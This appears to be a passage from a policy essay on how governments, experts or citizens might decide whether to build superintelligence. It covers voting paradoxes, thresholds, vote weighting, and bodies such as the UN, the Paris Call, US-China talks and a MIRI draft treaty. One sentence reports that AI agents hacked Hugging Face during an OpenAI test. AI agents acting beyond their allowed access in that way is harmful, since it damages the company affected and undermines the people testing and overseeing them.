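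*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) describes an experiment within the New Haven poll, in which half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. List and colleagues report that rankings on revenue sharing became more single-peaked mostly or entirely around the time each half discussed it. This is good evidence that the discussion caused the change, rather than the briefing papers or the news. But in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated deliberation on a computer and found that it tended to create inconsistent group preferences, rather than remove them, when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Campaigners and governments with a stake in superintelligence may well be biased in this way.

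### How often cycles occur

Cycles are very rare in national elections. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which voters rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of parties or candidates. Only the Peruvian presidential election of 2011 had no Condorcet winner, and even that cycle disappeared when they corrected for groups the survey had under-represented. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates and found cycles in 5 of 8,099.

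Few of these electorates could have had perfectly single-peaked rankings, because in large surveys almost every possible ranking has some supporters. But voters tend to prefer parties close to them on the left–right scale, so few people put a centrist party last, and a cycle occurs only if many people hold unusual rankings.

The same pattern holds in real elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections in their data. One of the exceptions was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. In head-to-head comparisons, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won the seat under ranked-choice voting.

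Condorcet winners are less common elsewhere. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 online polls, mostly small, and only 74% had a Condorcet winner, though some of the rest may have been ties rather than cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of a varied collection of rankings, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities, which have no equivalent of political left and right.

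A vote on superintelligence could resemble either. The four options can be ordered from least to most cautious, and if most people thought about them that way, a cycle would be unlikely. But some people care more about who controls superintelligence than about when it arrives, and they might rank the options as bloc 3 does. Bryson Gillette's American poll can't show how many such people there are, because respondents judged policies one at a time. If a few dozen governments voted instead of billions of people, ties would be more likely, and a single government could create a cycle by changing its ranking.

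### Majorities that contradict themselves

A treaty could avoid cycles by asking only yes-or-no questions, but a different problem can arise. Suppose a council may lift a ban on superintelligence only if the technology is safe and the public accepts it, and every member agrees that both conditions together would be enough. The council divides into three equal groups.

| | Is it safe? | Does the public accept it? | Lift the ban? |
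|---|---|---|---|
| First group | yes | yes | yes |
| Second group | yes | no | no |
| Third group | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two thirds of the council think superintelligence is safe, and two thirds think the public accepts it, yet two thirds oppose lifting the ban. The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces research on such problems to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on group deliberation in legal settings.

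If the council voted on each condition separately and lifted the ban when every condition passed, it would act against the wishes of two thirds of its members. If it voted directly on lifting the ban, it would keep the ban even though each condition had a majority who believed it had been met. More discussion would help only if it changed somebody's mind about safety or public opinion.

Voting on the two conditions separately makes the ban easier to lift than voting directly on the conclusion. Anyone who would lift the ban must think that both conditions hold, so a majority for lifting it always means a majority for each condition. But each condition can have a majority even when there is no majority for lifting the ban.

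Adding conditions widens the gap between the result of voting on each condition and the result of voting on the ban itself. Suppose the treaty also required that the benefits be shared and that no state could dominate the others, and four equal groups each doubted that a different one of the four conditions had been met. Every condition would pass with 75% of the vote, but nobody would want to lift the ban. Precise conditions make it clearer what everyone has agreed to, but the more of them a treaty contains, the more the outcome depends on whether the council votes on each condition or on lifting the ban.

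## Voting thresholds and voting weights

A council that votes on lifting a ban also needs a threshold for approval. In Bryson Gillette's American poll, support for superhuman AI could reach 66% if scientists declared it safe and everyone in the ambiguous group came to support it. That would easily pass under a simple majority but fall just short of two thirds. A three-quarters threshold could not be met while the 30% who said "never" kept to that answer.

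### The case for a simple majority

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May showed why a simple majority seems the natural rule for choosing between two options, such as lifting a ban or keeping it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the four conditions he used:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it treats all voters alike, so if two people swap ballots the result stays the same.
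- Neutrality: it treats both options alike, so if every voter switches sides the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: a voter who moves to an option never harms it, and breaks a tie in its favour.

May proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets all four conditions. A rule that keeps a ban unless two thirds vote to lift it breaks neutrality. The Encyclopedia compares such rules to the presumption of innocence, which also deliberately favours one verdict. May's theorem therefore doesn't count against supermajorities as such, but it means their supporters need a reason to favour one side. Requiring two thirds for either option would look neutral, but if neither side reached that threshold, the status quo would continue.

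In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae asked how many people should have to agree before a community imposes a policy on its members. He considered the question from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know which side they will be on. His answer was a simple majority, which Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. If 60 out of 100 people want a change, making it disappoints 40 and blocking it disappoints 60. Someone equally likely to want either option therefore has the best chance of getting their way if the larger side always wins.

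This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If each of the 60 gained one unit of welfare and each of the 40 lost three, the change would do 120 units of harm and only 60 of good. In general, if each loser loses k times as much as each winner gains, a change does more good than harm only when the share in favour is above k/(k + 1). That is two thirds if k is 2 and three quarters if k is 3. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed that total welfare is highest if each voter's weight is proportional to their stake. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, found that a simple majority is best in many settings where people don't yet know what they will want, but not always when their preferences are correlated.

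This is hard to apply to superintelligence, because supporters and opponents may not turn out to be winners and losers. If superintelligence killed everyone, its supporters would die too. Much of the argument about thresholds is therefore about mistakes rather than conflicts of interest.

### Decision costs and external costs

In a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, available as Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described two costs that a rational person would weigh when choosing a voting threshold. External costs are the harm the person expects from decisions that other people take against their interests. These fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody willingly agrees to be harmed. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise with the threshold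 and become very large near unanimity. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two, and Buchanan and Tullock saw no special merit in setting it at one half. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* notes that dictatorship would be the most efficient arrangement if only decision costs counted.

How high the voting threshold should be depends on how much damage a bad decision could do. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to accept moderate thresholds for most government services but to insist on near-unanimity where others could take away their basic rights or property. Since superintelligence could kill everyone, their reasoning seems to support requiring near-unanimity before anyone builds it.

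However, Buchanan and Tullock were asking when a group may interfere with what individuals would otherwise do. Companies may currently try to build superintelligence without anyone's permission, so the group would be deciding whether to ban it, and the developers would be the ones with property to lose. Requiring near-unanimity would protect their investors from the public. Buchanan and Tullock's theory partly addresses this problem because it also includes the harm from leaving matters in private hands. Someone who thinks an unregulated race is likely to kill them has good reason to accept a low threshold for a ban.

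### When only one mistake can be undone

Suppose 15 experts vote on whether a proposed superintelligence is safe. Each has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent.

| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving an unsafe system | Chance of rejecting a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 of 15 | 0.4% | 28% |

With the higher threshold, the panel is far less likely to approve an unsafe system and far more likely to reject a safe one. If the system was as likely to be safe as unsafe before the vote, the higher threshold is better when building an unsafe system is more than about five times as bad as rejecting a safe one. Most people would consider extinction much more than five times as bad as a delay.

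The panel can correct a wrong rejection by voting again the next year, but it can't correct a wrong approval. Voting every year therefore makes a wrong rejection less harmful, but it also gives the panel more chances to approve an unsafe system. If every system it voted on were unsafe, and its mistakes were independent from year to year, a panel that decided by simple majority would have a 64% chance of approving at least one within 20 years. Requiring ten votes for approval would reduce that to 7%.

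Experts read the same papers and can all be wrong for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when voters share evidence, the chance that a large majority is right levels off below certainty, for example at the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. A higher threshold protects people from a mistake that 55% of experts make, but not from one that 95% make.

Economists have also studied irreversible decisions that a group can put off. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, modelled people who can carry out a project now or wait, learn how it would affect them, and vote again. Under the main assumptions, the best threshold for a large group is between about 64% and 67%. They considered thresholds from a simple majority to unanimity, and a simple majority was the worst. This is partly because the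 threshold changes how people vote. When the threshold is high, supporters of a good project worry that it will fail in the second vote, so they are more willing to approve it at once. People are also more willing to put off a doubtful project, because a high threshold makes it less likely that others will push it through later.

The model gives weaker support for a cautious rule on superintelligence than it first appears to. The best threshold hardly changes, and if anything rises slightly, when the group can sometimes cancel the project afterwards, so irreversibility can't be the main reason for a cautious threshold. The main reason is that people learn more about their own interests between the votes. The model also has no outcome comparable to extinction. In groups of more than five, people do better on average if they must decide once and for all than if they can wait, even with the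 best threshold in each case. The option to wait can hurt a group, though never an individual deciding alone, because a later majority may use it to adopt something that does more harm than good.

### What waiting costs

A wrong rejection isn't fully correctable either, because anyone who dies during a delay loses whatever a superintelligence might have done for them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of the cases he models, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

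A rough calculation shows that his argument depends on how fast safety research is lowering the risk. INED's *All countries*, a table from France's national institute for demography, gives a world death rate of 7.7 per 1,000 people in 2026, or about 64 million deaths. If we assume, very generously, that a superintelligence would prevent all deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly, waiting a year would save lives on average if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If safety research was making progress that fast, even people who cared only about the present population should want to wait. If the risk had stopped falling, a threshold that kept the ban in place would, by their standard, lose lives every year. People who care equally about future generations would want to wait even if progress were much slower.

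The mathematician Olle Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's position as "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Older writing on voting doesn't settle the dispute. According to the encyclopedia article *Majority Rule*, Rousseau wanted more than a bare majority for important matters, unless they were urgent. Both sides agree that superintelligence is important, but Bostrom would add that it is urgent.

### Unanimity

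A unanimity rule protects every party from being outvoted, but the chance of reaching a decision falls quickly as the number of parties grows. If each party independently agrees with probability 0.9, the probability that all n agree is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.59 for 5 parties and 0.21 for 15. For 193 parties, the number of UN member states, it is about 1.5 in a billion. For unanimity to have an even chance, each of the 193 would need to be 99.6% likely to agree.

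A two-thirds rule would pass the same proposal almost every time. But supermajorities can be sensitive to small changes in support. If each of the 193 states were 60% likely to agree, the proposal would pass 99.8% of the time under a simple majority rule but only about 3% of the time under a two-thirds rule.

These figures assume that governments decide independently, which is unrealistic because they read the same scientific reports, follow allies and respond to the same disasters. If all 193 always voted together, the chance of unanimous agreement would be 90%, the same as for a single government. If they formed 15 independent blocs, each voting as one, it would be 21%. Rivalry lowers the chance. Two countries that each agree half the time would both agree a quarter of the time if they decided independently, but never if each refused whatever the other accepted.

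Governments would also bargain. Buchanan and Tullock point out that under unanimity all the others need each party's consent, so each can hold out for a larger share of the benefits, and the most stubborn do best. Under a two-thirds rule, the others could turn to someone else. A government that approved of a treaty on superintelligence might still refuse to sign until it received money, chips or concessions on an unrelated dispute. A unanimous vote also isn't always evidence of free consent. *Majority Rule* describes how early assemblies sought unanimity even if they had to shout down or threaten dissenters.

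Unanimity makes a ban on building superintelligence as hard to adopt as to lift. Companies are already trying to build it, so if every state had to approve a ban, one refusal would let them continue. Once a ban was in force, it would stay in force if any state refused to lift it. Supporters of a ban would therefore want unanimity only after the ban was adopted, and a treaty could set different voting rules for adopting and lifting it.

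### How much each vote should count

The calculations so far give each state one vote, so a person in a small state counts for much more than a person in a large one. A two-thirds majority of 193 states is 129, so 65 states can block a proposal. By Worldometer's 2026 figures, which are based on UN estimates, the 65 least populous member states, from Tuvalu up to Eritrea, have a combined 78 million people, or 0.94% of humanity. If each of their governments had the support of only half its people, a blocking minority could represent less than half a percent of humanity.

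Weighting votes by population would solve this problem, but it would give a few large countries a great deal of power. India would have about 3,700 times as many votes as Iceland. India and China together have 34.8% of the world's people, so those two governments could block a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority, even if every other government supported it.

In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise meant to give citizens of every country the same chance of affecting the result. Suppose each of a country's N voters decides by tossing a coin, and their government follows the majority. The chance that one person's vote decides the country's position is then about √(2/(πN)). If everyone is counted as a voter, that is about 1 in 800 in Iceland and 1 in 48,000 in India. An Indian's vote is about 61 times less likely to be decisive, so India should have about 61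 times as much power in the council as Iceland. In general, each country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population. When there are many members, voting weights proportional to the square root of population come close to achieving this.

| Basis of votes | India's votes for each of Iceland's | Smallest share of humanity able to block a two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 | 0.94% |
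| Square root of population | 61 | about 10% |
| Population | 3,670 | just over 33% |

Under the square-root rule, India and China would have only about 9% of the votes between them, and blocking a proposal would take at least 18 countries, even if they were the most populous ones. The rule is based on Penrose's model, which assumes that people vote independently, as if by tossing coins. If most Indians share an opinion because they have read the same newspapers or lived through the same events, the winning margin in India will be much larger than the model predicts, and the rule will give India too little weight. The case for weighting by population gets stronger the more people in the same country think alike.

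Weighting by economic power would give India roughly 100 times as many votes as Iceland. It would also let the United States and China together block a two-thirds vote, since they produce about two fifths of the world's output. Computing power is more relevant to superintelligence, because a verdict would have little effect if the countries with the most chips ignored it. But no complete public count of each country's computing power exists, so nobody could say reliably how India compares with Iceland. A bigger drawback is that a state could gain votes by building data centres, which would reward the race that a ban was meant to stop.

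A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts, usually one of states and one of people, as the Council of the European Union does for many decisions. India's vote would weigh the same as Iceland's in the first count and 3,670 times as much in the second. Small countries couldn't outvote most of humanity, and large ones couldn't impose a decision on most states. But if both counts required two thirds, the 65 smallest states could still block a proposal, and so could India and China together. A double majority ensures that any proposal that passes has broader support, but it also makes proposals less likely to pass.

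### Voting on how to vote

Governments would know which of these schemes suited them before negotiations began. Iceland would do best with one vote per state and India with votes by population. The United States has 4.2% of the world's people but many of its leading AI companies, so it would prefer weights based on wealth or computing power. Preferences about thresholds would be just as predictable. If a ban were in force, people who never wanted superintelligence would ask for a very high threshold for lifting it, and developers for a low one.

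Participants could vote on which voting rule to use, but that vote would need a rule too. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) examines which thresholds are stable, meaning that a group voting under that threshold would not replace it with another. In one example, ten people expect to vote on a series of proposed changes. Four have a 1% chance of supporting any given change, and the other six have a 99% chance. The cautious four would most like a threshold of eight votes, and the six reformers would most like a threshold of four. If the threshold starts at six, the reformers have just enough votes to lower it to four, but then the cautious four have enough votes to raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are stable. In another example, with five people, no threshold is stable.

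Barbera and Jackson's remedy is a separate and usually stricter rule for changing the voting rule, as many constitutions have. They show that every group has some stable pair of rules, and that requiring a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing the voting rule is always stable. This would prevent endless disputes once a rule was in place, but choosing the first rule would itself require a rule. Buchanan and Tullock recognised this regress and assumed unanimity at the founding stage without trying to justify it. For 193 governments, that would bring back the problem of reaching unanimity.

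Buchanan and Tullock thought unanimity was more realistic for rules than for policies because people choosing rules don't know how the rules will affect them. Card players can agree on fair rules before the deal, since nobody knows what hand they will get. But they admitted that this fails when people can predict lasting coalitions, and that a dominant group which expects to stay dominant has no selfish reason to share power equally. A single vote on superintelligence fits their theory poorly, because everyone knows the question and most governments could guess which side they would be on.

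Negotiators could restore some uncertainty by agreeing on the rule early, or by making it cover decades of decisions about AI. OpenAI's proposal for a series of capability limits would suit this better than a single vote on superintelligence, because a country that wanted to loosen one limit might want to keep the next. But uncertainty doesn't guarantee a good rule. In the experiment in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, people in groups of five chose voting rules before learning how much they would gain or lose from a project. Their choices leaned too far towards balanced rules, which gave minorities too little protection and considerably reduced the groups' total welfare.

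Another way out of the regress is to use a rule that states have already accepted. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an international conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Nobody designed this rule to favor one side of a vote on superintelligence. But it gives India and Iceland one vote each, and India could object that it never agreed to decide the future of humanity that way. A state that votes against a treaty can also decline to join it, so the losing side wouldn't have to accept the result.

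## Which body could decide

Since losing states can refuse to accept a result, the choice of body matters as much as the voting rule. Useful points of comparison are who sits on the body, how it votes, whom its decisions bind, and who would obey them. For example, the UN Security Council's order to North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons is legally binding, but North Korea still has them.

### The United Nations

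| UN body | Who sits on it | How it decides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | all 193 member states | one vote each, with a two-thirds majority on important questions | almost nobody, since most resolutions are recommendations |
| Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | nine votes in favour and no permanent member against | every member state |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | publishes reports | nobody |
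| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | governments, with companies and campaigners taking part | holds discussions | nobody |

The General Assembly has the best claim of the four to represent the world's governments. If it voted for a ban on superintelligence, most of its members could comply without changing anything, because no company on their territory is close to building it. The few countries whose companies might build it could ignore the vote. In 2017, a conference called by the Assembly voted 122 to one to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons took part, and none has joined the treaty since.

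The United States has opposed the Assembly on a much smaller matter. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* has no judge for its conditions, and the panel could fill that role, at least for the condition about scientific consensus. But its reports must inform policy without prescribing any, and they exclude military AI. The panel could report that most researchers now think people can control a superintelligence, but it couldn't recommend building one. It can still give blunt warnings. *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that in September 2026, after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling".

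The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice in governing AI and the panel gives them all the same evidence (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants ordinary people to have a voice there too, through community assemblies and global citizen deliberation. But the Dialogue has no power to make rules, so its participants cannot decide whether superintelligence is built.

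Only the Security Council can impose obligations on states that disagree. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every country to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups, without waiting for each to sign a treaty. The Council could in principle require every country to stop private companies from building superintelligence. But Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution, including one aimed at themselves. The Council could therefore enforce a ban most easily against countries that have little ability to build superintelligence.

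The veto can also prevent a ban from ending. In 1990 the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq without an end date, so lifting them required a new resolution that no permanent member opposed. American and British opposition kept most of them in place until 2003, although France and Russia had wanted to ease them years earlier. An open-ended ban on superintelligence would similarly last until all five permanent members were willing to lift it. If the ban had an expiry date, any one of the five could end it by vetoing its renewal.

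### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

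Such a framework would help with a conditional ban, since somebody has to test AI systems before anyone can say the conditions hold. But it wouldn't choose among the four options, and its prospects are poor. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to complete the framework. Aguirre reports that President Trump came to the UN in September and rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

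The Barbados summit also suggested what a broad membership would ask for. Participants wanted an initiative to keep the most advanced AI under human control, as well as regional pools of AI chips and more investment in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A body that included these countries would have to negotiate over access to AI as well as its dangers.

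### The Paris Call

Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Including companies makes sense because they would build a superintelligence, and a promise from OpenAI probably affects the pace of development more than one from most governments.

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They promised mechanisms for shutting models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta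 didn't sign. Governments and companies that dislike a declaration can decline to sign it, which allows the others to agree quickly but means the declaration can't decide anything for those who refuse.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Most companies near the frontier of AI answer to either the US or the Chinese government. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

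US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

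In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A joint statement about "super intelligence" could therefore be about chatbots or targeting software. The two governments would need a separate name for superintelligence before they could reach a verdict on building it.

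Trump and Xi also disagree on substance. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Ng (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

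A summit of two leaders can reach a decision only if both agree. Their agreement would not be legally binding, and the next American president could resume development. Even so, an agreement between these two to stop would halt more AI development than an agreement among all other governments.

### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted a binding version of such an agreement. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), any country can join, but an Executive Council makes the decisions. The council starts with the United States and China and can add other members later.

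Countries that joined would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored sites. Even at full speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

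The Council could take new decisions only by consensus, and either member could veto any action by the coalition's technical body. Other countries could recommend amendments, which the Council could reject, and could attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues think the agreement will be easier to adapt if few parties have to approve changes. They also think the consensus rule would protect it from short-term pressure to relax the limits.

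The halt would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting it but leave the details open:

- Research on preventing misalignment has a record of solving problems over several years.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

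World leaders could add others, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power.

These conditions are more specific than those in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but the draft's articles on duration and revision don't mention them. Lifting the halt would require an amendment, which needs consensus on the Council. Even if every condition held, the United States or China could keep the halt in force by refusing to agree. The MIRI draft is still clearer about who must be confident than an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would allow superintelligence only once "the international community is confident" that it can be controlled.

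The consensus rule could also prevent the Council from tightening the limits. Better algorithms have historically cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. The draft therefore restricts research, but if secret research kept up that pace for five years, a training run at the limit would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger does now. The head of the technical body could lower the limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both members approved it.

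Surprise inspections of suspicious sites would need consensus too, so either member could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the Council on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear inspections. But that board has 35 members and takes most decisions by majority. In 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council.

If the Council were deadlocked, a member country with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could still act alone, even against a country that had never joined. The draft recommends sanctions first but allows cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. Even if it were right to use force against a country that had never agreed to the ban, such threats would be much less convincing against the United States or China than against a small state. Either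 could also withdraw with a year's notice. It would then have to give up its large chip clusters, but nobody could easily force it to.

The proposal extends to countries outside the coalition because a narrower halt wouldn't last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and suggest starting with joint declarations and hotlines. The Shenzhen talks and the September safety channel resemble those first steps, but neither commits the two governments to going further.

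### A convention lasting one month

In January 2026 William MacAskill proposed a convention that would meet only when an intelligence explosion was close. A panel of leading experts would decide when that was, guided by measures of AI progress and economic growth. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and the problems it would create, such as new weapons, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital minds.

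Meeting late has advantages. Delegates would know more about what was coming and could use better AI to help them think. If the United States was well ahead, a month's pause would also use up little of its lead. If that lead was six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, the pause would take a sixth of it.

MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions. He considered giving other countries more power but thought this would make the plan much less feasible. His precedent is the UN Charter, which he says the United States wrote almost entirely. The 1945 San Francisco conference that adopted it took two months, although the great powers had already negotiated a draft. MacAskill also expects most of the drafting to happen beforehand. But treaties bind only the countries that ratify them, and American ratification requires approval by two thirds of the Senate,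 which could take much longer than a month.

Development would resume after a month unless governments extended the pause, so the plan doesn't risk an accidental permanent ban. The risk is that delegates who needed more time would have to accept whatever the United States offered. A commenter on the proposal also warned that the panel might announce an intelligence explosion that never came, and that governments might make generous promises only because they didn't expect to have to keep them.

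MacAskill also considers the objection that the United States might soon become powerful enough to break any treaty it signed. He replies that it might honor the treaties anyway, and that they could include safeguards, such as a requirement that an international collaboration carry out all further development. Such a safeguard would work only if the United States gave up control while it still had reason to.

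### A citizens' assembly and mutual assurance

Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that countries and companies could slow down without a world authority. They describe two linked races, one between companies and one between countries. American companies and officials resist regulation by saying that China would win, so ending the race between countries would take away their best argument.

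Landemore and Tang compare both races to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone would rather share the stag, so a hunter chases a hare only if they doubt the others will stay. The stag stands for progress slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the temporary lead a company or country gains by racing on.

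Some invented numbers show how assurance could work. Suppose a country values a shared slowdown at 10, racing while its rival slows down at 6, a race between both at 4, and slowing down while its rival races at 0. If the probability that its rival slows down is q, slowing down is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 6q + 4(1 − q), so slowing down is better if q is more than one half. Now suppose that monitoring would expose a cheating rival in time for the country to catch up, so that slowing down alone is worth 3 instead of 0. Slowing down is then better if q is more than one fifth, so monitoring helps even if nobody can punish a cheat.

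Landemore and Tang think this kind of assurance needs verification and a witness all sides find credible. Verification may be feasible. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and audit, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators see inside their systems. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits could reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

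Their argument depends on the players preferring a shared slowdown to winning alone. In the example, if racing alone was worth more than 10, a country would do better by racing whenever it expected its rival to slow down, and no witness could change that. Trump may see it this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Landemore and Tang would reply that the lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but Trump would have to believe that for their argument to work.

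Mutual assurance also doesn't settle what countries should agree on. In a stag hunt, the hunters all want the same thing, whereas one country might want a ten-year delay and another a permanent ban. Watching each other closely would help countries keep an agreement, but the assembly or someone else would still have to decide which agreement to make and when to end it.

A randomly selected assembly would represent humanity better than any UN body. With 1,000 members drawn in proportion to population, it would have about 350 from India and China and 42 from the United States. Random selection would make its result accurate to within about three percentage points, so a vote of 70 to 30 would be convincing but 51 to 49 would not. With only 100 members, like the Global Assembly of 2021, the margin would be about ten points. Members from authoritarian countries would need a secret ballot, and some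 might not trust it.

Like the Global Assembly, this assembly would have no power over governments, so its influence would depend on how much they feared ignoring it. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore's ideal is a global assembly together with local referendums, but she recognises that there may be too little time to organise them.

*AI and democratic publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more broadly that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation. It recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly disbands after it votes, so movements, parties and voters would have to keep defending its verdict for it to survive a change of government in Washington or Beijing.

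### A world government or a joint project

A world government would have the clearest answers to the four questions. Everyone could elect its parliament, which could decide by majority. Its laws would bind everyone, and its police could enforce them. In 1945 Albert Einstein argued that the United States should entrust the secret of the atomic bomb to a world government. He proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found it and then invite smaller countries to join. He feared another war more than the tyranny of a world government.

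Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a single world state would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states. Superintelligence makes his warning more serious, because a world government that controlled it might never collapse. Defenders of a global authority can reply that a federation with authority over advanced AI alone would be much less dangerous than a state with authority over everything. But the federation would still need enough power to stop the United States and China from building superintelligence, and both would have to agree to create it.

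A more modest idea is a joint international project, in which countries would develop advanced AI together rather than race. Votes could depend on how much each country contributed. Intelsat, an international satellite consortium that began in 1964, initially gave the United States about 61% of the votes on this basis. A joint project would remove one reason for its members to hurry, but they would still need a verdict on whether and when to build superintelligence, and countries outside the project would need some reason not to build their own.

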